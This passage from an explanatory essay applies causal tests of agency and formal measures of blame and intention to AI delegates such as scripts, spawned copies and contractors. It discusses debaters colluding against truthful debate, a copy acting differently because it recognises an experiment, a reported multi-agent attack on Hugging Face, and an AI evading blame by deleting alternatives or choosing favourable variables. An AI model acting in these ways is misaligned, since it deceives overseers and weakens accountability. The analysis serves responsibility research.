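The coarse model is exact for VCG voting, so the error of 0.062 comes from the network's imperfect learning. Median voting has a somewhat higher error but is still much better than the baseline.

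The random dictator produces large errors even for the baseline, because the choice of dictator affects pollution far more than the interventions do. The coarse model gives each country one stable goal, so it can't predict the result of a random draw. But once the dictators have been drawn, each country behaves exactly like one agent, because its dictator's utility function determines its choice. The poor result is therefore evidence against a stable collective goal, but not against goal-directed behaviour after any particular draw.

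The good result for median voting is weaker evidence than it seems, because the network can use every citizen's preferences to predict every country's α. For any set of pollution levels, setting α = 2(q + δ·Q) for each country makes the coarse model reproduce those levels exactly. A sufficiently accurate network could therefore fit any deterministic voting system, even one that made a country pollute more whenever its citizens wanted less pollution. The formal definition allows this because the model puts all the countries' preferences into one variable. The low error shows that pollution was predictable from the changes in preferences, but it doesn't show that the countries were pursuing goals.

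A stricter test would let each country's α depend only on its own citizens. VCG voting would still pass, because each country's A is the sum of its own citizens' a's. A comparison with a network that predicted pollution directly, without assuming any agents, would also be useful. If that network did equally well, the assumption of agency would not be improving the predictions. Jørgensen and colleagues describe the simulation as a theoretical illustration and proof of concept, and say they put simplicity ahead of realism.

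### Learning systems and language models

Jørgensen and colleagues discuss applications to AI systems but do not test any. Agents that learn by trial and reward often reach only approximately optimal policies, and the theory can allow for this with a rationality relation that accepts any rule close enough to the best. But the theory describes equilibria rather than learning, so it does not cover cases where agents that learn at the same time cycle through strategies without settling. For large systems, Jørgensen and colleagues suggest treating each trained policy as a single move in a larger game, which is easier to analyse.

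*Abstractions in Causal Models and Game Structures* (Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani, 2026), a related paper from the same conference, proves that a causal dependency in a coarse model implies one in the detailed model. An investigator can therefore look for causes in the coarse model and draw conclusions about the detailed one. There seems to be no published reply to the theory of collective agency yet.

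For language models, Jørgensen and colleagues suggest checking whether agents that share a memory or exchange messages act together toward a goal. They also discuss *debate*, a proposed safety method in which AI systems argue against each other to help expose errors. The method works only if the debaters really oppose each other. If they colluded, they could form a collective agent with a goal other than arguing truthfully.

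Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that results like Proposition 16 could help rule out such collusion. But the proposition applies only to debaters with fixed rules. Debaters that train against each other adapt to each other's rules, so the proposition does not rule out collusion that develops during training.

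## Tools, scripts and spawned copies under the causal test

In the opening example, an AI model processes refund claims with a script, a payment tool and a copy of itself. The classification below applies the 2022 test to each of these delegates. This extends the method of Kenton and colleagues, who do not discuss an AI's tools or copies.

The modeller gives the delegate's action its own variable and its own mechanism. The experimenter then holds every other rule fixed, including the rule of the AI that started the delegate, and changes the consequences of the delegate's actions in ways the delegate can learn about. There are three possible results:

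- **Instrument.** The delegate's rule does not adapt to the consequences of its actions, so its action is a chance variable.
- **Further decision of the same agent.** The delegate's rule adapts, and terminal edges connect it to the AI's own decisions.
- **Separate agent's decision.** The delegate's rule adapts, but for the sake of a utility that no terminal edges connect to the AI's decisions.

### Filing a report

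An assistant wants a user to read a report. It names one of two folders, R or L, and a delegate files the report. A is the folder the assistant names, D is the folder the delegate selects, X is the folder where the report ends up, and U is 1 if the user reads it and 0 otherwise. The graph is a chain, A → D → X → U. The report ends up in the selected folder with probability 0.95 and in the other folder otherwise. The user opens R with probability 0.9 and L otherwise. If the delegate selects R, the chance that the user reads the report is

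0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86

The delegate could be a script that selects whichever folder the assistant names. It could be a spawned copy of the assistant that aims to get the user to read the report and is told of any change in the user's habits. It could also be a contractor who earns a fee if the report ends up in folder L, and this case adds a variable P for the fee. The table shows which folder each delegate selects, and the chance that the user reads the report, when the experimenter makes the assistant always name R.

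| Delegate | Original set-up | User mostly opens L | Fee is for R instead of L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script | R, 0.86 | R, 0.14 | R, 0.86 |
| Informed copy | R, 0.86 | L, 0.86 | R, 0.86 |
| Contractor | L, 0.14 | L, 0.86 | R, 0.86 |

The script's rule stays the same in every column, so the script is an instrument. The copy's rule changes when the user's habit changes. This link is a terminal edge, because U has no effects to cut off and the copy would have no reason to switch if its selection did not affect where the report went. The copy's action is therefore a decision with U as its utility. The contractor ignores the user's habit and responds only to the fee, so its action is a decision with P as its utility.

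The experimenter has to look at the rule, because the chance of success is a poor guide to these results. When the user's habit reverses, the contractor's chance of getting the report read rises from 0.14 to 0.86, as high as the copy's, although the contractor has changed nothing.

The assistant's rule must also stay fixed. If the assistant could adapt, it would start naming L, the script would select L, and the user would again read the report 86% of the time. An observer might then attribute the assistant's adaptation to the script.

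The assistant's action is a decision with U as its utility, whichever delegate it uses. This is less obvious with the informed copy, which knows as much about the user as the assistant does and so ignores the instruction. The assistant then has no reason to name one folder rather than the other. But Algorithm 1 tries every setting of the other rules, including one in which the copy obeys, in which case the assistant names R or L according to the user's habit. Terminal edges therefore run from the mechanism of U to both decision rules, and Algorithm 2 gives both decisions the same colour.

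The result is different for a more obedient copy that wants the report to end up in the folder the assistant named, whether or not anyone reads it there. Like the script, this copy ignores the user's habit, but the experimenter can tell the two apart by rewiring the filing system so that selecting R usually puts the report in L, and vice versa. The script still selects R, while the copy switches to L so that the report still ends up in R. The copy's rule therefore has a terminal edge from the mechanism of X, and the algorithms treat it as a separate agent with X as its utility.

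So the copy that ignores its instructions to pursue the assistant's goal counts as the same agent as the assistant, while the copy that follows them counts as a different agent. This is odd if "same agent" is supposed to mean "under the assistant's control", but the colours in a game graph show only which goals the decisions serve.

### Responses that imitate a decision

Some scripts change their behaviour when the user's habit changes, but don't adapt to any consequence of their behaviour. Suppose a script takes the destination folder from a settings file, and the user's software updates that file each week with the folder the user opened most. After the habit reverses, the script selects L, and the user reads the report with probability 0.86, the same as with the informed copy.

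The script and the copy behave differently when the delegate's selection has no effect. The experimenter makes the filing system put each report in a random folder, tells the copy about this, and reverses the user's habit again. The settings file still changes, so the script still switches. The copy has nothing to gain by switching and, under the 2022 assumptions, keeps the selection that comes first in its order of preference. Because the script switches even when its selection has no effect, its link is not terminal, and the script is an instrument.

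A real language model might fail this part of the test. It might keep selecting the folder the user prefers even after learning that its selection has no effect, much as the model in Arghal and colleagues' mazes sometimes picked up a useless key. Algorithm 1 removes the terminal mark after a single such response, so it would class the copy as an instrument even if it adapted perfectly whenever its selection mattered. For language models, it seems better to compare the size of the response when the selection has an effect and when it doesn't than to require no response at all in the second case.

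Showing that a delegate is an instrument takes much more evidence than showing that it isn't. One response that passes both terminal-edge tests is enough to establish a decision, but calling something an instrument is a claim about every change the experimenter could have made. An experimenter who changed only the user's habit would find no difference between the script, the contractor and the obedient copy. A copy that nobody had told about the new habit would also look like a script, because it would keep selecting R and succeed only 14% of the time.

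A copy might even keep selecting R because it recognises the experiment. Suppose the company revokes the file access of any delegate that departs from its instructions, and the copy values keeping its access more than getting one report read. It will then select R even when it knows that the user opens L. Its choice depends partly on access, but the model above has no variable for access. An experimenter who added that variable and removed the penalty would see the copy switch to L.

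### Leaving the assistant out

Suppose a modeller has records of which folder the script selected and which reports the user read, but not of the assistant's instructions. The model is now D → X → U. The mechanism of D includes everything that determines which folder the script selects, such as the instruction. When the user's habit reverses, the assistant names L and the script selects L. The rule for D appears to adapt, so the algorithms label the script's action a decision with U as its utility.

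The thermometer's label changed to "decision" in the same way when the modeller left out its blueprint. An investigator who has only a tool's activity log would also label the tool a decision, and would need the prompts behind the tool calls to trace the choice to the assistant.

Leaving out the script instead does not change the labels of A and U in this example. The graph becomes A → X → U, and the script's copying becomes part of the mechanism of X.

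A script that the assistant writes for itself needs one more variable, the script's text. The assistant chooses the text, like the blueprint, and the computer that runs it follows a fixed rule for turning text into actions. In the refund example, the fifty-dollar limit is part of the text. If customers began to submit many false claims for forty-nine dollars and the model rewrote the limit, the text would change but the computer's rule would not. A modeller who drew only the running script would see the script's rule change and might call it an agent.

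### A tool with its own training objective

Suppose a software vendor supplies a filing tool and retrains it every Sunday to keep storage costs low. Folder L is cheaper, so the tool selects L whichever folder the assistant names. On Monday the experimenter makes R the cheaper folder. The tool still selects L on Tuesday, but selects R after Sunday's retraining.

An experimenter who allows only a day for adaptation will therefore classify the tool as an instrument, while one who allows two weeks will find a decision that has storage cost as its utility and belongs to an agent separate from the assistant. The result depends on whether the creation process is part of the system, as it does for a frozen policy or a thermostat.

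How the tool is retrained also matters. If a program collects the latest costs and retrains the tool without human help, the experimenter can fix the behaviour of the vendor's staff, change the costs, and still see the tool's rule change. Here the tool and its training program adapt together. If the rule changes only when an engineer notices the new costs and orders a retraining, fixing the engineer's behaviour stops the rule from changing. The engineer's order is then the decision, and the tool is the engineer's instrument.

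If the vendor retrained the tool to maximise the number of reports that users read, the tool's rule would have a terminal edge from the mechanism of U. Algorithm 2 would then give the tool and the assistant the same colour because they share an objective, even if the vendor had never heard of the assistant.

### A change that arrives in a prompt

A spawned copy usually has fixed weights, so it learns about the user's new habit by reading a message. As with the notice about the icy floor, a modeller can treat the message either as an observation, which leaves the copy's rule unchanged, or as part of the process that sets the rule. The structure of the 2022 models limits this choice slightly.

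Suppose the modeller adds the message as an event, N, and leaves the user's habit in the mechanism of U. An accurate message changes whenever the habit changes, so there is an arrow from the mechanism of U to N. But N already has its own mechanism, the rule for writing the messages. Kenton and colleagues allow each event exactly one mechanism, so Algorithm 1 rejects this model.

To keep the message as an observation, the modeller has to model the habit as an event too. Let H be the folder the user currently prefers, with arrows from H to both N and U. The copy's rule is then "select the folder named in the message". A change in H changes the message and the selection, but not the rule.

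The experimenter can still test the copy in this model by changing how reliable the messages are. Suppose a message names the right folder with probability c. A copy that follows the messages gets the report read with probability

0.86c + 0.14(1 − c) = 0.14 + 0.72c

Following the messages is best if c is above one half, and doing the opposite is best if c is below it. At c = 0.2, a copy that follows them succeeds 28.4% of the time, and a copy that does the opposite succeeds 71.6%. A copy with no record of past results cannot find out that the messages have become unreliable, so it will keep following them. A copy might learn to do the opposite if it can see the results of its last fifty filings, or if it receives another message warning about the first kind.

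The same question arises about the record and the warning, because a modeller can treat these as observations too, and there is no obvious point at which to stop adding observations. A frozen model's output is always a fixed function of its weights, its context (all the text currently available to it) and random noise, so a modeller who treats the whole context as observations will never see the rule change. Abel and colleagues raised this problem about adaptation in general.

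A remark in the 2022 paper gives a reason to stop earlier. Kenton and colleagues say that their method reliably classes humans as agents because humans usually adapt once they know that the consequences of their actions have changed, and it is easy to tell them about such a change in natural language. If telling a person counts as giving them a chance to change their rule, it seems that telling a language model should count too.

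Unlike a person, who remembers the news, a copy loses it when its context ends. One way to handle this comes from the 2022 account of repeated trials, in which the mouse learns from one trial to the next. The experimenter could give a copy the message once, at the start of a session, and then have it file a series of reports. If the message changes how the copy files all the later reports, it has changed the copy's rule for that session. A new session without the message would begin with the old rule.

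Under this convention, the informed copy makes decisions within a session, but its frozen weights do not adapt from one session to the next. The convention is mathematically optional, but it has the advantage of treating people and language models alike while they can remember what someone has told them.

### A human and a robot with one goal

The informed copy and the assistant get the same colour because they share a utility. The 2022 algorithms give the same colour to any agents that share a utility, which Kenton and colleagues recognise as an error. Their example is an *assistance game*, formerly called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. A human and a robot take turns to act, and all their actions affect a single utility. Only the human knows the human's preferences, so the robot has to infer them from what the human does.

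This violates the first assumption behind Theorem 1, because the human's and robot's decisions all connect to the same utility and so form one group. Kenton and colleagues believe that Algorithm 1 still produces the right mechanised graph, but Algorithm 2 wrongly assigns every decision to one agent.

A version in which the human and the robot each act once shows what the merged graph gets wrong. The human wants a report filed in folder L or folder R, with equal probability, and points at one of them. The robot sees which folder the human points at and files the report. Their shared utility is 1 if the report goes in the folder the human wants and 0 otherwise. Two conventions always work: the human points at the wanted folder and the robot uses it, or the human points at the unwanted folder and the robot uses the other one. If the human follows one convention and the robot follows the other,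 the report always goes in the wrong folder.

The single agent in the merged graph would be strange, because it would know the preference when it pointed but have forgotten it by the time it filed the report. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a condition on memory, *sufficient recall*, might separate the two.

### Sufficient recall as a repair

An agent has *perfect recall* if its decisions come in an order and, at each one, it knows all its earlier choices and everything it knew when it made them. Hammond and colleagues define a weaker condition, *sufficient recall*, which an agent meets if the links of strategic relevance among its own decision rules form no cycle. They require it of every agent for a different purpose, to guarantee that the game has at least one Nash equilibrium in which each agent randomises separately at each decision.

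Kenton and colleagues do not describe the repair in detail. A natural version is to take each group of decisions that Algorithm 2 gives the same colour, check the links among their rules, and split the group into the fewest parts such that none contains a cycle.

The repair gives the right answer in the pointing example. The human needs to know the robot's rule because it determines what pointing will achieve, and the robot needs to know the human's rule to work out what pointing means. Each rule is relevant to the other, which makes a cycle, so the repair separates the human from the robot.

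Copies are a harder test. Suppose an assistant starts two copies, and each files half of a report without seeing what the other does. Their shared utility is 2 if both halves are in folder R, 1 if both are in folder L, and 0 if they are in different folders. As in the matching game with simultaneous picks, each copy's rule is relevant to the other's, so the copies count as two agents under the repair. Jørgensen and colleagues reach the same verdict about two agents with the same payoffs, who can get stuck with the lower payoff.

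Now suppose the second copy can see where the first has filed its half. If it responds well to either choice, only one link remains, as when Ben saw Ann's pick, so there is no cycle and the repair leaves the two as one agent. The copies still have the same weights, the same goal and separate contexts, and this case differs from the previous one only in what the second copy can see.

The same thing happens to the human and the robot if the human states their preference outright. The robot no longer needs to know how the human points, so one of the two links disappears and the repair merges them into one agent again.

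Merging is arguably harmless in these cases if the aim is to predict what the group does. When the second copy watches the first, the first expects a match wherever it files, so it chooses R and the pair gets 2, as a single agent would. The merged graph therefore predicts the behaviour correctly. But this means that sufficient recall detects whether a group can settle its rules as a single plan, not how many agents made the plan.

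The answer also depends on how rational the copies are. Hammond and colleagues note that one could define a similar recall condition for any assumption about rationality. If the second copy only has to respond well to what the first actually does, the cycle returns, as it did for Ann and Ben. The repair then splits the copies again. The pair can also get stuck at 1 again, so the split is at least consistent with their behaviour.

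The repair can also divide something that most people would call one agent. Suppose one assistant files the first half of the report, has its context cleared, and then files the second half with no record of where it put the first. Its two decision rules form the same cycle as those of the two copies, so under the repair it would count as two agents, one before the reset and one after. Some people might accept this, since the assistant after the reset knows no more about its earlier choice than a second copy would. But a person doing the same task could also forget where they put the first half, and few would say they had become two people.

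With three copies, the repair may not give a definite answer. Suppose two copies each file a section without seeing the other's choice, a third sees both choices and files the index, and their shared utility is 1 if all three parts are in the same folder and 0 otherwise. The first two copies' rules form a cycle, so those copies must be in different groups. The third copy's rule forms no cycle with either, so it could be grouped with either one. Both arrangements use two groups, and the condition doesn't favour one over the other.

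### Copies that share weights

All these tests, including leave-one-out, assume that an experimenter can change one copy's rule without changing the other's. Both the 2022 model and the mechanised games of Hammond and colleagues allow this by giving every decision its own rule variable.

The assumption that each decision rule can be changed independently is hard to satisfy for copies of one model. Retraining the model to change how one copy files reports also changes the other copies, and the assistant too if it runs on the same weights. Adding the weights to the graph does not fit the 2022 framework. If the weights were an event, they would need arrows to the copies' rules, and the framework does not allow arrows from events to rules. If they were a mechanism, they would govern several decisions, but each mechanism is supposed to govern only one event.

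The difference affects what the copies can achieve. Suppose two copies have the same weights and the same prompt, and each selects R with probability r, using separate random noise. Their chance of choosing the same folder is

r² + (1 − r)²

which is 1 if r is 0 or 1. They can therefore match perfectly without communicating and without any interest in matching. Two clockwork toys of the same make would also go the same way. Agreement between copies is thus weak evidence that they are pursuing a goal together.

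If two identical copies with identical prompts must choose different folders, and each independently chooses R with probability r, their chance of success is 2r(1 − r), which is at most one half. Two agents with separately adjustable rules could succeed every time, one by always choosing R and the other by always choosing L. An ordinary game graph includes this solution, but the copies cannot reach it because they share the same rule.

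Giving the copies different prompts removes the obstacle. If one prompt contains the words "you are copy 1" and the other "you are copy 2", the same weights can produce a different rule for each copy. This suggests treating the weights as fixed background and defining each copy's mechanism as the rule the weights produce from that copy's prompt and earlier context. An experimenter could then tell one copy about a change without telling the other. To impose a rule that a copy would not follow, such as filing at random, the experimenter could use software to replace the copy's output, and tell the other copies about it. The assumption of separate mechanisms then holds for changes made through prompts and software, but not for retraining.

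With the mechanisms defined this way, shared weights don't determine whether two copies get the same colour. A copy prompted to pursue low storage costs has a different goal from the assistant, so it is a separate agent if it adapts to those costs. A model from another company whose goal is for the user to read the report gets the assistant's colour. Many instances also won't necessarily act as one. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), which describes an investigation by the AI evaluation organisation METR and Redwood Research, reports that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined an attack on the company Hugging Face in July 2026.

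Shared weights may still matter to how copies reason about one another. The two copies that each file half of a report without seeing the other's choice can get stuck choosing L, because a best response treats the other copy's rule as fixed. But a copy that knows the other has the same weights and an equivalent prompt might conclude that if its reasoning leads to R, the other's will too. It would then compare the 2 from both choosing R with the 1 from both choosing L, and choose R.

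Copies that reason this way avoid the lower payoff, as a single agent would, even though neither can see what the other does. They would still count as separate agents under sufficient recall, because its links come from the assumption that each rule can change while the other stays the same. Whether they are better described as one agent or two therefore depends on whether they treat their choices as independent, which an experimenter cannot determine from their weights or the game graph.

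## What the classification changes about responsibility

Once someone has fixed a model, the causal test can settle whether a delegate is an agent. Deciding who is responsible for what the delegate does also requires a theory of responsibility. For example, a company may have to pay for damage caused by a script that makes no decisions. According to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), respondents in an earlier study held both developers and users responsible for harm that machines caused, but expected developers to pay more. Beckers (2023) argues in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* that a definition of responsibility that applies to AI systems should require only a minimal notion of agency.

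*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) divides moral responsibility into causation, blameworthiness and intention, but leaves open how the three should combine.

### The degree of blameworthiness

An action's *degree of blameworthiness* for an outcome is how much likelier it made that outcome than an alternative would have, with a discount if the alternative was costly. For an action a, an alternative a′ and an outcome φ,

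δ = max(0, P(φ | do(a)) − P(φ | do(a′)))

blame relative to a′ = δ × [N − max(0, c(a′) − c(a))] / N

Here c is the expected cost of an action, and N is a number greater than the cost of any available action. A larger N gives costs less weight. The degree of blameworthiness of a is the formula's highest value over all the alternatives.

The degree always concerns a particular outcome. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine an agent who can pull a lever. If the agent does nothing, six people die. If the agent pulls it, five still die, but the sixth dies with probability 0.2. With costs set aside, an agent who does nothing has a degree of 0 for the five deaths and 0.8 for the sixth.

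Costs matter when the better action demands a sacrifice. If Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, δ is 1, but few people would blame him. If we set the cost of dying at 95 and N at 100, Bob's degree of blameworthiness is 0.05.

The probabilities are those from before the action, and they need not be the agent's own. A doctor who never read a drug's warnings may honestly believe the drug is safe for a patient with a heart condition. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would use the probabilities the doctor should have had.

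### The wrong instruction

In the report-filing example, the bad outcome is that the user doesn't read the report. Suppose the assistant names folder L when it should have named R. The assistant could also have itself filed the report in R. If reports always end up where the assistant files them, the probability that the user doesn't read the report would then have been 0.10. The table leaves out costs.

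| Delegate | Chance of an unread report if the assistant names R | If it names L | Blame for naming L instead of R | Blame for naming L instead of filing directly in R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Informed copy | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Contractor who earns a fee for L | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0 | 0.76 |

The copy corrects the mistake, so the wrong instruction does no harm. The contractor would have used L anyway, so the instruction makes no difference there either. But handing the contractor the task raises the chance of an unread report from 0.10 to 0.86. The assistant is therefore responsible for its choice of delegate, and it would be just as blameworthy if it had named the right folder.

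Costs can change which choice matters most. If the cost of filing directly is 3 units higher than that of delegating, and N is 10, the 0.76 in the last column falls to 0.53, which becomes the assistant's degree of blameworthiness with the contractor. With the script, the degree is 0.72, because naming the right folder would have had no extra cost.

These numbers depend only on how the delegate responds to the instruction, not on how the delegate is classified. The obedient copy is a separate agent, which wants the report to end up in whichever folder the assistant named, but a wrong instruction gives 0.72 for it, the same as for the script. The informed copy and the contractor both have 0 in the fourth column, although the algorithms assign the copy to the same agent as the assistant and the contractor to a different one.

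The classification affects which other choices one can assess for blame. The contractor could have chosen R, so its choice of L has a degree of blameworthiness of 0.86 − 0.14 = 0.72. The script had no choice to make, so any further blame falls on whoever wrote it or decided to use it.

When the delegate is adaptive, it also matters whether a wrong instruction is a single event or part of a practice. Suppose a copy wants the user to read the report but knows about the user's habits only from the assistant. One unexpected wrong instruction (an object-level intervention) does as much harm as it does with the script. But a known practice of naming the wrong folder (a mechanism intervention) does no harm, because the copy adapts to it.

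### Effects that pass through other agents

A total effect can hide how much of the harm depended on someone else's response. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2023), in *Agent-Specific Effects*, study a simulated hospital in which an AI recommends treatments for a patient with sepsis and a clinician can override them. If a different recommendation would have saved the patient, the treatment itself may have been better, or the recommendation may have led the clinician to act differently. To separate these, they compare three scenarios:

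1. The AI makes the alternative recommendation, and everything follows from that.
2. The AI makes its actual recommendation, and everything happens as it did.
3. The AI repeats all its actual recommendations, but the clinician acts as they would have acted in scenario 1.

The difference in outcome between scenarios 3 and 2 is the *agent-specific effect* through the clinician, and it can be large. Triantafyllou and colleagues ran simulations in which the clinician had fairly high trust in the AI, and examined alternative AI actions that would have raised the chance of success by more than 0.8. For nearly 40% of those alternatives, the effect through the clinician alone exceeded 0.75. Calculating such effects from records requires assuming how random noise influences each variable, and a wrong assumption can make the estimates much worse.

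*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) divides the total effect of an action into the part that passes through later decisions and the part that passes through the state of the world. In one simulated case, a clinician accepted an AI's recommendation of mechanical ventilation, and the treatment failed. Giving the patient drugs to raise blood pressure instead would have succeeded with probability 0.82. Of this effect, 45.6% passes through the later decisions of the clinician and the AI, and 54.4% through the patient's condition.

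They suggest using this division to assign blame more precisely. One might expect the clinician to foresee how a treatment affects the patient, but not how an unfamiliar version of the AI would respond. The clinician would then receive 73.5% of the blame for the action, and the other 26.5% corresponds to the AI's responses.

The classification of a delegate does matter here. In the filing example, the instruction affects the report only through the delegate's selection, so the whole difference of 0.72 passes through another agent's decision when the delegate is the obedient copy, but not when it is the script. If we excused the assistant for everything that passed through another agent, we could not blame it for an instruction that the copy carried out exactly as the script would have. The 2024 proposal avoids this result because the excuse depends on what the assistant could have been expected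 to predict, and the copy's obedience is easy to predict.

The method can also give too little weight to an agent that acts only by instructing others. In another simulation, a language model tells two robots which objects to collect and where to deliver them. When the experimenters make one robot pick up a green object instead of a pink one, the language model responds by sending that robot to a different destination. The method attributes all of the effect that passes through agents to the robot and none to the language model, because the language model can't change the environment directly. An AI that worked entirely through delegates would also score zero for its responses, however much they shaped what the delegates did.

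### Intention

Two assistants can be equally blameworthy for hiring the contractor but do it for different reasons. One wants the user to miss the report, and the other only wants to save itself the work. If we ignore costs, both have a degree of blameworthiness of 0.76.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives a causal definition that separates intended outcomes from side effects. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if guaranteeing the same outcome under some alternative action would make that alternative at least as good for the agent. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intends to get the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if he were sure to get it anyway. If the car were sure to be destroyed anyway, he would still start the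 fire, so its destruction is a side effect.

In symbols, suppose the agent follows policy π and could have followed π̂. The outcomes of a set of variables Y are candidates for being intended if

E_π[U] ≤ E_π̂[U, with Y fixed at the values it would have under π]

The set Y must also be as small as possible, which keeps side effects out. The assistant that wants the report to go unread satisfies this condition. Filing directly would be just as good for that assistant if the user were certain to miss the report in exactly the cases where they would have missed it with the contractor. The assistant that wants to avoid work would still prefer the contractor, so the unread report is a side effect for it. It is also a side effect for the contractor, who wants only the fee. When the work-avoiding assistant hires the contractor, each agent's decision makes an unread report much more likely, but neither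 agent intends it.

Ward and colleagues fix the outcomes only in the circumstances where the agent's choice matters, which corrects a fault they find in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's 2018 definition of intention. Suppose a recommender wants a user to keep watching, and its best result comes when the user falls asleep with the app on. The 2018 definition implies that the recommender intends this result, even though it can't make anyone fall asleep. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if its decision is a cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world. An assistant that wants the report to go unread therefore can't intentionally cause this by naming L to a contractor it knows would use L anyway, but it can by hiring the contractor.

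An investigator rarely has access to an AI's own model, so Ward and colleagues adapt Kenton and colleagues' causal test. They guarantee an outcome and see whether the system changes its behaviour. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the prompt added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended aspirin. This change is evidence that it had intended to get the user medical help.

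The same test gave a doubtful result when a user asked for a translation of French instructions for making the explosive C-4. GPT-4 translated them, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised the instructions until the prompt named the explosive, or that the name may have led it to give more weight to avoiding harm. Their definition also covers only a single decision, so applying it to an assistant that hands work to a copy requires assessing each decision separately or extending the theory.

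Under the criminal law doctrine of *innocent agency*, someone who uses an unwitting person to commit a crime is the principal offender, as if they had done the act themselves. The usual example is a poisoner who gives a nurse a contaminated syringe. The nurse is legally an instrument, but not under the causal test, because a nurse who learned what the syringe contained would refuse to use it. The legal category depends on what the person knew and whether the law can hold them responsible, while the causal test depends on whether their behaviour adapts to consequences. If the nurse knows about the poison and freely chooses to inject it, the law generally treats the nurse as a principal, and the supplier may be liable for helping or encouraging the crime.

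### Whether an AI could shed responsibility

Using an adaptive delegate moves an AI's blame to an earlier choice without reducing it, because the degree of blameworthiness takes every alternative into account. Suppose an assistant wants the report to go unread, so it hires the contractor and names R. Its instruction is correct, which would clear it if responsibility depended only on the last instruction. But hiring the contractor instead of filing directly still has a degree of blameworthiness of 0.76.

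Suppose the assistant didn't know about the fee, but thought there was a 20% chance that the contractor earned one for using L, and otherwise expected the contractor to act like the informed copy. The assistant would then put the chance of an unread report at 0.2 × 0.86 + 0.8 × 0.14 = 0.284, and its degree of blameworthiness would be about 0.18. If the contractor's terms were in a document that the assistant should have read, the degree would return to 0.76 under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's rule about probabilities. If the assistant had no way to find out, it would remain about 0.18. An unpredictable delegate can therefore reduce the assistant's responsibility, but only to the extent that the assistant could not reasonably have foreseen what the delegate would do.

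A more elaborate strategy is to remove the alternatives. If the assistant deletes its own access to folder R, it can no longer file the report there, and handing the task to the contractor may be the best action left. An investigator would then have to assess the deletion. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) addresses the general problem of how agents should choose their strategies if they know how responsibility will be attributed.

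A convenient choice of variables is harder to guard against. A modeller can leave out the script's selection without changing the result, because the calculation uses only the assistant's action and the final outcome. Naming L still raises the chance of an unread report by 0.72. But leaving out one of the assistant's own choices does change the result. If the model starts after the assistant has hired the contractor, the only alternatives are naming R and naming L, so the assistant's degree of blameworthiness is 0.

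A model based on activity logs can accidentally omit an agent's choice. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes an agent A that gives a task to an agent B, which obtains sensitive data from an outside service. The log records B's request but not that A started the task, so a model based on the log would have no variable for A's choice. The paper proposes measuring the proportion of actions for which an investigator can recover the full chain of delegation.

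Judgments about intention are even more sensitive to the choice of variables. In one version of the trolley problem, an agent diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where it hits a man and stops before reaching five others. If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition implies that the agent intends to hit him but not to kill him. If one variable covers both, the definition implies that the agent intends his death. They think the single variable is appropriate when the agent can't imagine hitting the man without killing him. An AI that chose the variables for its own assessment could separate an act from its harm in the same way to present the harm as a side effect, which is a good reason for someone else to choose them and to check whether the judgment changes under other reasonable choices.

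### Whether a separate agent's choice reduces the first agent's responsibility

Some people hold that it does. The contractor could have selected R, and the assistant could not make that choice for it, so on this view the two should share responsibility for the bad outcome. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019) provide a way to divide it in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*. They define the blameworthiness of a group, then split it among the members using the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory that averages what each member adds over every order in which the members could join.

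Ignoring costs, the assistant alone could have reduced the chance of an unread report by 0.76, the contractor alone by 0.72, and the two together by 0.76. The assistant adds 0.76 if we count it first and 0.04 if we count it second, so its share is the average, 0.40. The contractor's share, by the same method, is 0.36.

Sharing blame in this way gives an agent another way to reduce its own. Suppose the contractor passes the report to a second contractor, who also uses L, and either of them could have put it in R. The assistant's share falls to 0.28, although its decision to hand over the report was just as harmful. Someone who favours sharing can reply that another agent did have a chance to prevent the outcome, and that an assistant that deliberately arranged the longer chain is also to blame for doing so.

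The opposing view is that a second agent's choice adds a responsible party without excusing the first. A person who hires a killer is no less guilty because the killer agreed. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's original definition fits this view because it compares each agent's action with that agent's own alternatives. Under it, the assistant's degree of blameworthiness is 0.76 and the contractor's is 0.72. These need not add up to 1 because they are not shares of a total.

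Judging agents one at a time can excuse a whole group. In an example from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, fish stocks collapse because every fisherman in a large group overfishes. If each justifiably expected the others to overfish, each has a very low degree of blameworthiness, because holding back alone would probably have changed nothing. Together they could have prevented the collapse, so the group's degree of blameworthiness is close to 1. Friedenberg and Halpern developed their definition of blameworthiness to deal with cases like this.

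Experiments on how people assign blame offer some support to each side. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports that when only one party intended the harm, participants attributed more causality and blame to that party, whether it was a human or an AI and however far it was from the outcome. That fits the view that acting through someone else is no excuse. But the study also attributes more causal control to the party that carried out the act than to the one that instigated it, which is the main reason to think that a second agent's choice matters. When a human and an AI both intended the harm, participants attributed more causal responsibility to the human, even when the human was further from the outcome.
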